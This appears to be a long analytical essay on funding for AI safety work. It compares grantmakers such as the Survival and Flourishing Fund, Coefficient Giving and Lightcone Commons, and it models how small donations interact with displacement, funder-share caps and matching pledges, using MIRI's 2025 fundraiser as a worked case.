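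A round takes six to eight months, which is too long for a group that is about to run out of cash, so the fund also makes speculation grants throughout the year. Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers chooses the "speculators" who approve these grants. Most recipients have the money within a month of approval. The fund then deducts the grant from whatever the round recommends. In 2025, for example, MATS had a speculation grant of $95,000 and a recommendation of $289,000, which left $194,000 still to be paid.

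If the recommendation is smaller than the speculation grant, the organisation keeps the difference. The Secure AI Project had already received $520,000 when the round recommended $383,000, so it kept $137,000 more than the recommenders intended. The excess across all organisations was $0.59 million in 2025 and $0.85 million in 2024, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). That is a small cost for getting money to the other organisations several months earlier.

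Applications also usually need a speculation grant to enter a round. Over 95 per cent of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had received one. Recommenders can add an application without one, but rarely do. An applicant with an unusual project therefore usually has to convince a speculator before looking for one enthusiastic recommender. Habryka is removing this requirement from Lightcone Commons, where he also wants evaluators to be free to ignore applications outside their expertise.

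### Too little time and too little money

In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, blogger and three-time recommender Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) recalls struggling to find worthy applications in 2021. He found plenty in 2024 and even more in 2025, when many came from organisations that were growing beyond what the fund could support. The size of the rounds fits his account, as the fund stayed within its estimates in 2021 and went well over them in 2024 and 2025. Tallinn has also called the competition for the fund's money "ridiculously contested".

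Mowshowitz worked well beyond the required hours in 2024 and 2025 but still could not seriously investigate every promising application, so he relied heavily on rules of thumb. The twelve recommenders were responsible for $34.33 million, an average of $2.9 million each. Mowshowitz gave low priority to training and other work that builds the field, partly because he expected other recommenders to favour it. If several recommenders had made the same assumption, a good training programme could have missed out on funding without anyone judging it to be bad.

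The lack of time makes the shortage of money harder to prove, since a recommender who has only skimmed an application can't be sure it deserved a grant. Mowshowitz also wrote his post to help donors find organisations he liked, which gave him a reason to stress how many there were. Tallinn's behaviour is better evidence, because he repeatedly gave more than the fund had announced and would have had little reason to if the additional applications had looked weak.

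More money would not solve the shortage of time to evaluate organisations. In December 2026, Mowshowitz wrote in *Giving Tuesday* (2026) that he had not had time to update his list of organisations that year. Donors who had relied on it in 2025 would have had to use an old list or do more of the evaluation themselves.

### How the other funders work

The other funders differ in whose money they use and who makes the decisions.

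| Funder | Source of money | Who decides | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy clients, ideally giving at least $1 million a year | Clients, on staff advice; staff for its own funds | At least $60 million in 2025 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Its own assets; not seeking donations | Staff of about eight | Grants of $100,000 to $15 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | The fund's managers | $30 million raised over three years |
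| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | Foundation staff, mainly through calls for research proposals | About $10 million for AI safety in 2025 |
| Manifund | Donors who use its platform | Donors and individual regrantors | About $3 million in the first half of 2026 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Public donations and larger funders | Part-time grantmakers | Historically about $6 million a year |
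| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz, other funds and smaller donors | Each funder, usually with evaluators' advice | $45 million forecast for its first round |

Natalie Cargill, a barrister, founded Longview in 2018. About half of its 25 or so staff work on AI safety. They look for projects on their clients' behalf, so an organisation may need to impress both Longview's staff and a client it has never met.

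Macroscopic focuses on the welfare of AI systems, cooperation between advanced ones and preventing the misuse of AI. It finds most of its grantees itself. One exception was a joint call for proposals on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offered about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, and promised decisions within eight weeks. Applications closed on 23 October. Funders that normally ignore unsolicited proposals can therefore open to applications for a short time, but only for projects on a subject they have chosen.

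JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at BlackRock, founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2023 to fill urgent gaps quickly. Manifund began the same year and can also pay within days. It publishes its proposals, and its regrantors can each spend a budget without a committee's approval. Manifund suits a new project that needs a small amount of money soon, but not one that has to keep its plans private.

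Schmidt Sciences mainly supports academics. Its 2026 AI2050 fellowships went to 28 researchers, six of them senior, as ELLIS (2026) reports. The programme deals with AI's long-term benefits to society, a much wider subject than preventing severe harm. A university professor has a better chance of funding from Schmidt than a think tank that lobbies for new laws.

The Long-Term Future Fund used to be the obvious place for an individual researcher to ask for $50,000. It made 100 to 200 grants a year, each between $5,000 and $200,000. But it hasn't published an account of its grants since early 2024, and in April 2026 it announced that it was in transition and looking for new leaders, so its payments may be late. The Survival and Flourishing Fund can't fully replace it for individuals, who first have to find a charity to receive the money for them.

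Lightcone Commons may fill part of that gap. It accepts applications from individuals and has imported recent ones from the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund. Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs the forum LessWrong, built the platform to open the S-process to more donors. Habryka at first expected it to distribute $15 to $25 million in its first round, but the platform's forecast rose to $45 million. The round's grants were decided by mid-November, according to Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*.

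A donor on the platform can follow one or more evaluators or choose projects directly. Habryka recommends that donors spend about 10 hours if they don't yet know the evaluators, and about 50 if they want to choose projects without them. Evaluators need at least 40 to 50 hours to start and another 20 to 30 for each round. They receive 2 per cent of the money they direct, and the platform charges a further 3 per cent, with discounts for the largest donors. An evaluator who directs $1 million in a first round would earn $20,000 for perhaps 60 to 80 hours of work.

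This pay could ease the shortage of time that Mowshowitz describes, but it gives evaluators a reason to recommend what large donors already like. An evaluator trusted by a donor with $10 million to give can earn up to $200,000, before any discount, while one who finds excellent projects that no donor wants to support earns nothing. Habryka encourages evaluators to share their reasoning with the other participants, which may help donors notice when an evaluator is merely agreeing with them.

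### Who decides independently

Tallinn, Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences are the funders most independent of Coefficient, since each has its own money and makes its own decisions. Tallinn is not independent of the AI industry, because he has a stake in Anthropic, but his choices differ from those of a conventional foundation. In the 2025 round, about $2.5 million went to biosecurity, by JuanGarcia's count, and smaller amounts went to work on fertility, longevity and forecasting. Tallinn also wants to fund efforts to restrict AI, including speed limits, liability laws and off-switches.

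The Survival and Flourishing Fund is now less independent of Moskovitz than Tallinn is, because Moskovitz supplied 46 per cent of its 2026 main round. The fund uses its own recommenders, so Coefficient's staff do not control the grants, and an organisation they have rejected can still win Moskovitz's money there. But if he stopped giving altogether, Coefficient and the fund would both lose income in the same year, and the fund would probably return to about its 2025 size.

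Lightcone Commons depends less on Tallinn, since his promised contribution is about a ninth of the funding forecast for its first round. No participant can block another's grant, so Tallinn could fund a project that Moskovitz declined to support.

Sharing a platform may still make funders' decisions more alike. By default, they can see how every evaluator ranks its priorities, and they may also read the same written assessments. An applicant who makes a bad impression on one respected evaluator could lose several potential donors at once. The shared information could also help a good applicant whom only one evaluator has noticed. Which effect is stronger will depend on whether donors follow different evaluators or the same few.

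Longview's clients have the final say over their own money, but Coefficient helps to pay Longview's running costs, so Longview's staff may hesitate to criticise Coefficient even if no one asks them to hold back. The Long-Term Future Fund has also relied on Coefficient's support, and its current independence is hard to judge because of its transition. Manifund's regrantors make their own decisions, but their independence is of limited use if the donors behind their budgets also fund the larger organisations. The same may be true of the donors to the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

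### Which grants they could replace

The average grant in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round was about $549,000. If Coefficient stopped giving a small policy group $500,000 a year, one successful application to the fund could replace the money, perhaps after a speculation grant had covered the first few months. The Long-Term Future Fund or Manifund could help a single researcher. Lightcone Commons could fund either, and promises to notify successful applicants about two months after the deadline and pay them within another month.

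Organisations that need several million dollars have fewer choices. Macroscopic makes grants of up to $15 million, and Longview could persuade one or more clients to contribute. The Survival and Flourishing Fund seldom recommended more than $1 million for one organisation in 2025. A group with a budget of $5 million would probably need to raise money from several funders, each with its own timetable and idea of what the group should do.

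Almost none of these funders could match Coefficient's largest grants. Coefficient gives Redwood Research about $35 million a year, more than Tallinn put into the entire 2026 main round. It gives Epoch AI nearly $23 million a year, and Macroscopic's largest usual grant would cover only two-thirds of one year. Longview might be able to replace one of these grants if its clients agreed, but it would have little left for other grantees that lost their funding at the same time.

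If Tallinn, Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences dropped all their present grantees to rescue Coefficient's, they could cover about a seventh of the $1 billion that Coefficient expects to commit in 2026, with $34 million from Tallinn, up to $100 million from Macroscopic and $10 million from Schmidt. That could save many small organisations, or four or five large ones.

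## What an extra dollar does when a larger funder is present

A donor with $1,000 can't replace a grant from Coefficient Giving, but might hope to add to one. The usual objection is that the donation would only displace Coefficient's money, because if Coefficient intends a research group to have $2 million in total, it will give $1,000 less when someone else gives $1,000.

Benjamin Todd's *Despite billions of extra funding, small donors can still have a significant impact* (2021) contains the standard reply. Todd's example is the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which had recently received $11 million from Open Philanthropy. Another $1,000 would either add to the centre's budget or free Open Philanthropy to grant $1,000 elsewhere. He argues that in either case the gift does about as much good as the last $1,000 Open Philanthropy gives away. The reasoning is sound but depends on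 some assumptions that often fail in AI safety.

### The value of a partly displaced gift

Todd expects the real outcome to be a mixture of the two. Suppose a donor gives d dollars and the larger funder responds by cutting its own grant by a fraction f of that amount. The grantee ends up with (1−f)d more than it would have had, and the funder has fd left for other uses. Let vA be the value of a further dollar to the grantee, and vM the value of the larger funder's marginal dollar, both in the donor's own judgement. The gift is then worth

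V = d[(1−f)·vA + f·vM]

The table shows this for a $10,000 gift when a dollar does twice as much good at the grantee as at the larger funder's margin (vA = 2 and vM = 1).

| Fraction displaced (f) | Extra money for the grantee | Extra money for the funder's other grants | Value of the gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $0 | 20,000 |
| 0.5 | $5,000 | $5,000 | 15,000 |
| 1 | $0 | $10,000 | 10,000 |

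Full displacement halves the value of this gift. If vA equals vM, f drops out of the formula and the donor can ignore displacement. Todd reaches that case by assuming that the large funder keeps giving to each grantee until the last dollar there does no more good than it would elsewhere. A funder that stops sooner, for example because it doesn't want to dominate a group's budget, leaves vA above vM.

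The donor also has to share the funder's judgement. A donor who thinks half of Coefficient's marginal grants achieve nothing should halve vM. One who thinks those grants do harm, perhaps by training people who go on to speed up AI development, could make vM negative. That donor would then do better to keep the money than to make a fully displaced gift.

The result also changes if the funder would hold the saved money instead of spending it now. vM is then the value of a later grant, reduced by the chance that it comes too late to matter. If a dollar would do as much good later as now, but has only a 50% chance of reaching a project in time, vM falls from 1 to 0.5 and the fully displaced $10,000 is worth 5,000. If the funder would never spend the money, vM is zero and the original objection is correct.

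Money is less likely to sit idle now than in 2021, because Coefficient is giving much more. But a staff shortage can leave money idle whatever the budget, because saving $1,000 on one grant doesn't give a grantmaker another hour to evaluate the next.

No funder publishes its f, so donors must guess it from how and when the funder makes decisions. Redwood Research has a two-year grant from Coefficient, and a gift in the first year probably leaves that grant unchanged. But at renewal, Coefficient may notice Redwood's larger reserves and offer less. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014) described a similar link between one year's donations and Good Ventures' later grants as "very indirect and rough", since giving was hard to predict and the grants were usually round numbers. Displacement could be higher for Resolution, because Coefficient might pay less of the conditional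 part of its grant if another donor covered some of the computing.

### When a cap reverses the effect

Some grantees and funders set a funder-share cap, a limit on the part of a budget that one funder may supply. Let M be the large funder's contribution, O everyone else's, and s the cap. The rule M ≤ s(M + O) rearranges to

M ≤ [s/(1−s)]·O

If the large funder wants to give more and only the cap prevents it, each outside dollar allows it to give another s/(1−s) dollars, where s is the cap. With a cap of one half, a think tank that raises $100,000 from other donors can accept another $100,000 from Coefficient. With a cap of one third, it can accept only $50,000.

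The unlocked money has to come from somewhere. It leaves another use worth vM and goes to one worth vA, so the gain on it is only the difference. An outside dollar is worth

vA + [s/(1−s)]·(vA − vM)

which is the displacement formula with a negative f. The table again sets vM at 1.

| Cap (s) | Dollars unlocked by one outside dollar | Value if vA = 2 | Value if vA = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.50 | 2.5 | 1 |
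| Two fifths | 0.67 | 2.67 | 1 |
| One half | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Two thirds | 2 | 4 | 1 |

With a cap of one half and vA = 2, the grantee receives two dollars that do 4 units of good, while the funder's other grants do 1 unit less, for a net value of 3. When vA equals vM, the match adds nothing, because Coefficient has moved a dollar between two equally good uses. If vA is below vM, the match reduces the gift's value.

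If the large funder would otherwise never spend its money, vM is zero and the same outside dollar is worth 4. Idle money therefore makes a gift less valuable when it displaces the funder's spending and more valuable when the funder matches it.

These figures hold only while the cap limits the grant. If a think tank has $1.2 million from other donors and $1 million from Coefficient, Coefficient's share is below a cap of one half, so the next outside dollar unlocks nothing. The value of vA also falls as the budget grows. If the think tank needs $200,000 to hire two good researchers, one donor's $100,000 and the $100,000 it unlocks will pay for both. A second donor's $100,000 would add another $200,000, including the unlocked money, but the think tank might have no comparable use for it.

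### What Coefficient reports about caps

The best evidence that caps matter comes from Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). Many of Coefficient's top grantees want only a minority of their funding from any single source. Coefficient reports that this can create an implicit match, in which a dollar from another donor unlocks about a dollar from Good Ventures. The amount is slightly less than a dollar, because Good Ventures' share has to stay below half. Coefficient has also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches to encourage grantees to find other donors.

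Coefficient wants other donors to join it, and it does not name the grantees with caps or say how much money those caps have held back. There is also no general cap, since one of its recent grants supplies all of Resolution's initial funding. A donor who hopes their gift will lead Coefficient to give more should ask the group whether it has a cap, and whether Coefficient would have given more if the group had raised more elsewhere.

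In the same article, Coefficient Giving estimates that it can typically point outside donors to opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. It gives several reasons, including that Good Ventures chooses not to fund some work. If a cap of one half were the only reason, a donor's dollar would be worth 2vA − 1 (with vM = 1), so vA would have to be 1.5 for the lower estimate and 3 for the higher one. For the higher estimate, Coefficient would have to know of groups where another dollar did three times as much good as its own marginal grant, and still be unable to give them that dollar. A few small policy groups may fit that description, but probably not enough to absorb large sums.

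Policy groups have a further reason to want other donors, because who funds them affects their influence. For example, a group working on European policy benefits from recognisably European funders. A gift to it can therefore help even if Coefficient cuts its own grant by the full amount, a benefit the displacement formula leaves out. Todd adds that a small donor makes an organisation less dependent on one foundation only if the donor decides independently. Someone who copies Coefficient's list of grants would probably stop giving to a group at about the time Coefficient did.

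### Two kinds of formal match

In August 2023, Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grants to the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund, both run by EA Funds, with a matching offer. It promised $2 for every $1 that other donors gave over six months, up to $3.5 million per fund. In *EA Funds organisational update*, Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy wrote that the matching money would otherwise probably have gone to its other long-term grantmaking projects. Donations therefore brought the two funds money they would otherwise have lost, but probably at the expense of those projects. If the other projects were half as valuable per dollar as the funds, a donor's dollar did twice as much good as it would have done without the match. Counting all the matching money as a gain would make it three times as much.

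By 21 December, the Long-Term Future Fund had claimed its full $3.5 million match, which required $1.75 million from other donors in four months. EA Funds had forecast about $120,000 a month, or $480,000 over that period. The Infrastructure Fund had claimed only $1.3 million, but the $650,000 other donors gave to it was also more than double the forecast for that fund. The match may have attracted some of this money, but the public appeals that went with it may have too, and December is always a good month for fundraising. EA Funds has since replaced the Long-Term Future Fund with the Transformative AI Fund (*The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*).

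The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets applicants ask for part of their money as a matching pledge. This is optional, and Tallinn calls it an experiment to encourage applicants to raise money more widely. Applicants choose the matching rate, such as $0.25, $1 or $4 from the fund's donors for each dollar raised. The fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* gives the example of a fictional Beta Institute that asks for a standard grant of $35,000 and a two-to-one match on up to $50,000 of donations. If the fund recommends $100,000 in total, Beta receives the $35,000 outright and must raise $32,500 to claim the other $65,000.

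Asking for a match also increases an applicant's chances. The fund's software compares the value of the grant alone with the value of the grant plus the outside money needed to claim it. If a recommender scores a group's first $100,000 at 10 and its second at 6, and the group is sure to claim a one-to-one pledge of $100,000 in full, the software multiplies the recommender's scores for that group by 16/10, or 1.6.

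This calculation credits the pledge with all the outside money needed to claim it. But gifts also count if donors promised them before the pledge existed and paid afterwards, or if the donors had never heard of it. The multiplier is too high to the extent that these gifts would have come anyway. Impact can also be counted twice if a donor claims to have unlocked the fund's dollar while the fund claims to have attracted the donor's. Both claims may be true, but each takes credit for both dollars, so adding them together counts two dollars as four.

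For a donor deciding after the announcement, what matters is whether the group would have claimed the whole pledge without the donor's gift. If r is the matching rate and p is the probability that at least the donor's portion would have gone unclaimed, the expected value of a dollar is

vA + r·p·(vA − vM)

The pledges are not legally binding, which lowers p a little further. But a group can claim part of the pledge without reaching its whole target, once it is due at least $10,000 for a quarter.

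### MIRI's 2025 fundraiser

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) ran a match of this kind in December 2025, in its first fundraiser in six years. It expected to end the year with $10 million in reserve and to spend about $8 million in 2026. It needed $6 million more to hold two years' spending, and hoped to get $4.4 million from donors and $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (MIRI, 2025). It told donors that it would receive the fund's money only if they matched it. The fund's announcement had listed $1.39 million as a matching pledge, so MIRI may have been due to receive about $0.2 million whether or not donors matched it.

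MIRI raised $1,802,437 from about 350 donors and claimed the full match, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). The total of $3.4 million was 57 per cent of the target. The 195 new donors gave 38 per cent of the donated money, which fits the fund's aim of broadening its grantees' support. But MIRI's leaders also published a bestselling book that year, so nobody can tell how many of the new donors came because of the match.

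The 350 donors to MIRI's appeal together unlocked an average of 89 cents of matching money per dollar, but in hindsight almost none of them unlocked anything individually. Donations ended $202,437 above the $1.6 million needed to claim the whole match, so MIRI would still have claimed all of it without any one gift smaller than that surplus. Donors had no way of knowing this when they gave. Before 25 December, MIRI had received only $514,853, less than a third of what it needed. A donor who then thought the appeal equally likely to succeed or fail could expect a gift of $10,000 to unlock about $5,000. Another $1,287,584 arrived from Christmas Day onwards, but even MIRI's first count in January showed a total only slightly above $1.6 million.

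If MIRI had not asked for a match, the fund would probably have recommended an ordinary grant, perhaps a smaller one without the multiplier. MIRI in effect risked money it might have received unconditionally in order to make a better appeal to donors. That matters when judging the matching programme, but not to someone deciding in December whether to give, because the condition was already in place by then.

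In January, an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete MIRI's fundraiser, which was then about $2.8 million short by MIRI's count. If this donor would have filled any gap, an extra $10,000 given in December, before the match ran out, would have brought in $10,000 of matching money and reduced the anonymous donor's gift by $20,000, leaving MIRI with the same total. The support of 350 people may also have persuaded the anonymous donor to give at all.

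Dustin Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million shortly afterwards, when the target had already been met or nearly met. This suggests that smaller donors had not displaced much of his gift. But his money greatly reduced the value of the next dollar to MIRI, which now had about three years' spending in reserve. A careful donor in December could have estimated f and p well and still been wrong about vA.

### Waiting for someone else to pay

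Displacement gives donors a reason to hide their plans. In GiveWell's example, Alice and Bob would each fill a charity's entire funding gap if the other did not. Suppose the gap is $100,000 and each of them has $100,000. Each values filling the gap at 3, giving $100,000 to their own second-choice charity at 2, and giving to the other's second choice at 0. If both offer to pay, they split the cost and give what is left to their second choices. The table shows Alice's result first.

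| | Bob offers to pay | Bob waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice offers to pay** | 4, 4 | 3, 5 |
| **Alice waits** | 5, 3 | 2, 2 |

Alice and Bob each do best by waiting if the other will pay, and by paying if the other will not. Alice therefore gains if she can convince Bob that she will never pay, even if that isn't true. If only one of them waits, their combined result is still 8, but the one who waits has taken advantage of the other. If both wait and neither pays, the charity they like most gets nothing and the combined result falls to 4. In practice, waiting can also do damage even if one of them eventually pays, because a charity that is short of money may lose staff in the meantime.

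A dominant funder is well placed to win this game. Individuals give mostly in December, so the funder could wait until February, see what each group had raised and fill the remaining gaps. Every group would reach its target, but each dollar from other donors would reduce the funder's own giving by a dollar (f = 1). The economist S. Nageeb Ali told GiveWell that donors might take a couple of years to notice that their gifts made no difference, but would eventually respond (*A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016*, 2016). Some might then give to less effective charities.

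### How funders have tried to stop it

GiveWell and Good Ventures worked on this problem for charities in global health, where funding gaps are easier to estimate than in AI safety. Their first remedy, in 2014, was for Good Ventures to announce its grants before the December giving season, so that later gifts would add to them. GiveWell also avoided frequent updates on how much each charity had raised, and planned to post a notice only when a charity was sure to raise as much as it could use well.

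That year, a donor told GiveWell of a plan to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worms. GiveWell thought SCI could use $6.3 million, while the donor favoured a higher limit. If GiveWell adjusted for the gift, it would recommend $1 million less from others and SCI would still end up with $6.3 million. If the donor had kept quiet until the end of the season, SCI would have had $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target at $6.8 million, halfway between these totals. In effect, it agreed with the donor on an f of 0.5 so that they could discuss their plans honestly.

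For 2015, GiveWell considered three policies for how Good Ventures should fund GiveWell's recommended charities: filling whatever gaps remained, matching individual gifts, and paying a fixed share of the need. It rejected matching partly because individuals' choices would then determine where Good Ventures' money went. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) settled on a 50 per cent share, with an exception for $24.9 million of needs that GiveWell considered too important to risk leaving unfunded. The resulting recommendation was about $44.4 million. GiveWell dropped this formula in 2016, when Good Ventures began to base its giving to these charities on its overall budget and priorities. But Coefficient Giving's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later (2016 update)* repeats the concern behind the formula, that a reputation for closing every good funding gap would drive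 other donors away.

Ben Hoffman, in *GiveWell*, criticised the figure of 50 per cent. He argued that a fixed split makes sense only if effective altruists are very bad at cooperating, which nobody had seriously tested. He also thought that Good Ventures' fair share was above 80 per cent because it was so much richer than the other donors. In an exchange quoted in *How should large donors coordinate with small donors*, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky replied that individual giving was expected to grow, and that it would grow less if Good Ventures paid for everything. Hoffman's figure better describes who could pay at the time. Karnofsky's answer depends on a forecast about donors' behaviour, for which he offered little evidence.

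Ali preferred a fixed share to matching because it gives the other donors a clear target without negotiating with each of them. His conversation with GiveWell also produced a compromise, in which the large funder pays half of each gap, waits, and then fills half of what is left. For a gap of $1 million, it would first pay $500,000. If individuals gave $200,000, it would add $150,000, leaving the charity $150,000 short. An extra $10,000 from an individual would cut the second payment by $5,000, so f is 0.5. In a variant, the funder guarantees the charity 80 per cent of the gap. It would then add only $100,000, and the individual's extra $10,000 would displace $10,000, because the first payment and individual donations would still total less than the guaranteed $800,000.

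Donors can also follow Mowshowitz's advice not to insist on being the funder of last resort, who pays only when a key project would otherwise collapse. If donors look only at what the next dollar would do, an organisation can attract money by leaving its best work unfunded and asking for help to save it. This raises its vA in the formula without making it any better, and an organisation that protects its core work looks less deserving by comparison.

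Participants in Lightcone Commons share the cost of a grant in proportion to their budgets. This is a version of splitting, and it means none of them gains by waiting for the others. If all thirteen AI safety funders followed that rule in 2026, Coefficient would pay 54 per cent of any grant they all wanted to make, close to GiveWell's old half. But the rule covers only money on the platform, and Coefficient makes most of its grants elsewhere.

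## Work the largest funder does not pay for

An outside gift is least likely to displace Coefficient Giving's money when it pays for work Coefficient would not have funded. Good Ventures declines to fund some subjects and some political groups, and foundations can't give to election campaigns. Some organisations refuse money from people who work at AI companies. Coefficient's staff also lack the time to examine every good proposal, especially small or unusual ones. Coefficient estimates that the donors it advises can do two to five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. That is plausible for well-chosen gifts, but some projects lack money because informed funders considered and rejected them.

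### What Good Ventures declines

Coefficient's staff recommend grants, but Good Ventures decides whether to pay for them. In 2024, Good Ventures announced that it was leaving a few small areas that together made up less than 5 per cent of its annual giving. That would be less than $35 million a year if it was giving about $700 million, the amount Coefficient planned for 2023. Good Ventures said rapid growth had stretched its leaders too thin because each new area took a lot of their time. It also said that Coefficient's staff had not made the decision, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

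Good Ventures did not name the areas. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (Todd, 2024) lists Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems could be conscious, outreach to high-school students, and the rationality community, a network of people and organisations around the forum LessWrong. Many readers of the announcement assumed that Moskovitz was protecting his reputation. He replied that this explanation was too narrow, because he also had limited energy, attention and political influence, which he considered scarcer than money. A donor with fewer public commitments may not face the same limits, and could find good projects that Good Ventures declined for reasons unrelated to their quality.

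Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and a conference centre in Berkeley, lost most of its funding in this period. The withdrawal began before the announcement. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* records $2.96 million over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for Lightcone's work outside LessWrong and some new projects. In *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a fundraising appeal from late 2024, Habryka writes that Good Ventures would no longer accept any recommendation to fund Lightcone. By then, Lightcone's budget had shrunk from $8 million to $3 million a year, and it had about $200,000 in the bank.

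Good Ventures was only partly responsible for Lightcone's funding shortfall. Lightcone had also lost FTX's support and had returned about half of what FTX gave it in a settlement. Tallinn, another large funder, was not free to replace Good Ventures. He had helped pay the settlement, and in exchange he planned to withhold half of any future grants to Lightcone until he had recovered $1.29 million. About half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders could not vote on Lightcone because of conflicts of interest, often friendships with its staff.

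Individuals filled some of the gap. In 2023, the cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb gave Lightcone $1 million each, the blogger Scott Alexander gave $100,000 and Patrick LaVictoire gave $50,000. They had some evidence that Lightcone's work was good. Habryka quotes a 2020 survey in which Coefficient asked people doing work it valued what had helped them get there. By Coefficient's estimate, LessWrong had cost $46 per unit of impact, compared with $88 for 80,000 Hours and $223 for the Centre for Effective Altruism and its forum. The survey reached only people who had already entered the field, many of whom read LessWrong, and Habryka was quoting it to raise money. But the data came from Coefficient, the funder that was leaving, so poor results are unlikely to be why Lightcone lost the money.

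Another funder can also step in. A contributor to the forum discussion *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* reports that Good Ventures had funded much of the work on invertebrates and wild animals at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. The Navigation Fund, McCaleb's foundation, promised to support the insect research through 2026, but the other projects had no secure funding. The contributor also suspected that research on digital minds had lost significant funding and found only short-term replacements.

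Conservative policy groups are a more disputed case. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient's work on AI governance and policy, acknowledged in late 2024 that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre advocacy. But he said other donors had millions of dollars, possibly tens of millions, available for such groups, and that his team had found few proposals worth funding in years of searching. Habryka replied that Coefficient didn't know most of the people who could do this work. If Muehlhauser is right, a donor can help more by finding a capable founder than by offering another $50,000, but a donor who knows conservative policy circles can find such founders and fund them if Habryka is right.

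Coefficient Giving thinks right-of-centre groups benefit from having right-of-centre funders, just as European groups benefit from having European ones. A gift from a known Democrat can pay a conservative think tank's salaries as well as any other gift, but opponents can use it to question whose views the think tank represents.

Good Ventures can close these gaps by changing what it funds, and it has partly done so. On 1 October 2025, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that Good Ventures would again support work on digital minds and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy grants, case by case. MIRI is also on Todd's 2024 list, but Moskovitz gave it $10 million in early 2026. A donor using that list would have given to MIRI just as it became one of the better-funded groups of its size.

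### Lobbying and election campaigns

US tax law makes money for politics harder to raise than money for research. A gift to a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code is deductible, but the charity can spend little of it on lobbying. A gift to a group under section 501(c)(4) is not deductible, but the group can lobby freely. A donor with a marginal tax rate of t gives up only 1 − t dollars after tax for each dollar given to a charity. For the same sacrifice, the lobbying group gets 1 − t dollars, so each of its dollars has to do

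1/(1 − t)

times as much good to be the better choice. At a tax rate of 35 per cent, that is 1.54 times. Donors who claim no deduction lose nothing by giving to the lobbying group, which makes them well suited to this kind of giving even if their gifts are small.

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, has a separate political arm called the Action Fund. Todd reports that neither received money from Coefficient in 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $1.1 million to the Center and $1.6 million to the Action Fund that year, and Todd thought both could use more. A single wealthy donor willing to forgo the tax deduction could fill a gap of this size.

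Foundations can't contribute to candidates' campaigns, and federal law limits what each person can give. The Federal Election Commission's *Contribution limits for 2025-2026* (2025) lists a limit of $3,500 per candidate per election for the 2025–26 elections. Primaries and general elections count separately, so one person could give a candidate $7,000 (Inside Political Law, *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026*, 2025). These limits ran until 3 November 2026. The Commission adjusts them for inflation every two years, and the previous limit was $3,300, so the next one will probably be slightly higher.

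Moskovitz could give a candidate no more than $7,000, the same maximum as a software engineer. A candidate needed at least 100 donors to raise $700,000 from people concerned about AI safety. Moskovitz could not give more if others gave less, so their gifts did not displace his. Someone who persuaded 20 friends to give the maximum raised $140,000, more than almost anyone could contribute by earning a higher salary.

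Parties can accept larger gifts. A person could give $44,300 a year to each of a party's national, Senate and House committees, or $132,900 in total, according to the FEC's *Contribution Limits Chart 2025-2026* (2025). But a party can spend that money on candidates who have no interest in AI. Very rich donors can also give unlimited sums to super PACs, which are groups that campaign independently and must not coordinate their spending with the candidate.

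Contribution limits make it useful to have many donors, but each gift may do little good, because the candidate may lose, or may win and then drop the issue. US law also bars foreign citizens from giving unless they are permanent residents, so a British engineer without permanent residency would have to support AI policy in another way.

### Evaluators that refuse AI company money

METR's tests of AI models are of little use to governments or the public if people suspect that a company could punish METR for bad results. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR has not accepted payment from the leading AI companies for evaluations. But it has to compete with those companies on pay, because it needs staff who understand the latest safety research, and many of them could work there instead.

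METR also refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of the companies that build the most advanced models. An Anthropic engineer therefore can't give METR $20,000 of her salary, even if she has no influence over Anthropic's safety decisions. A programmer at a bank can give the same amount, so for a donor who thinks METR is the best place to give, the bank salary is more useful even if it is lower.

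Independent donors can also pay for research that companies would have little reason to fund. METR's *Why donate?* mentions a randomised trial which found that experienced software developers overestimated how much AI tools helped them. A company selling those tools would probably not have commissioned the trial.

METR's independence has limits. It discloses that AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. A company that disliked METR's conclusions could make future testing harder, even with no donation to withdraw. As worded, METR's rule on gifts also covers employees but not outside investors, who may have more money at stake. Tallinn, for example, could give despite his stake in Anthropic.

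Epoch AI accepts company money of the kind METR turns away. Its *Support us* lists paid model evaluations for xAI in 2025 and a small benchmark project for Anthropic in 2024. Epoch discloses its clients so that readers can allow for possible bias. A donor who thinks disclosure is enough will see less need to replace company money.

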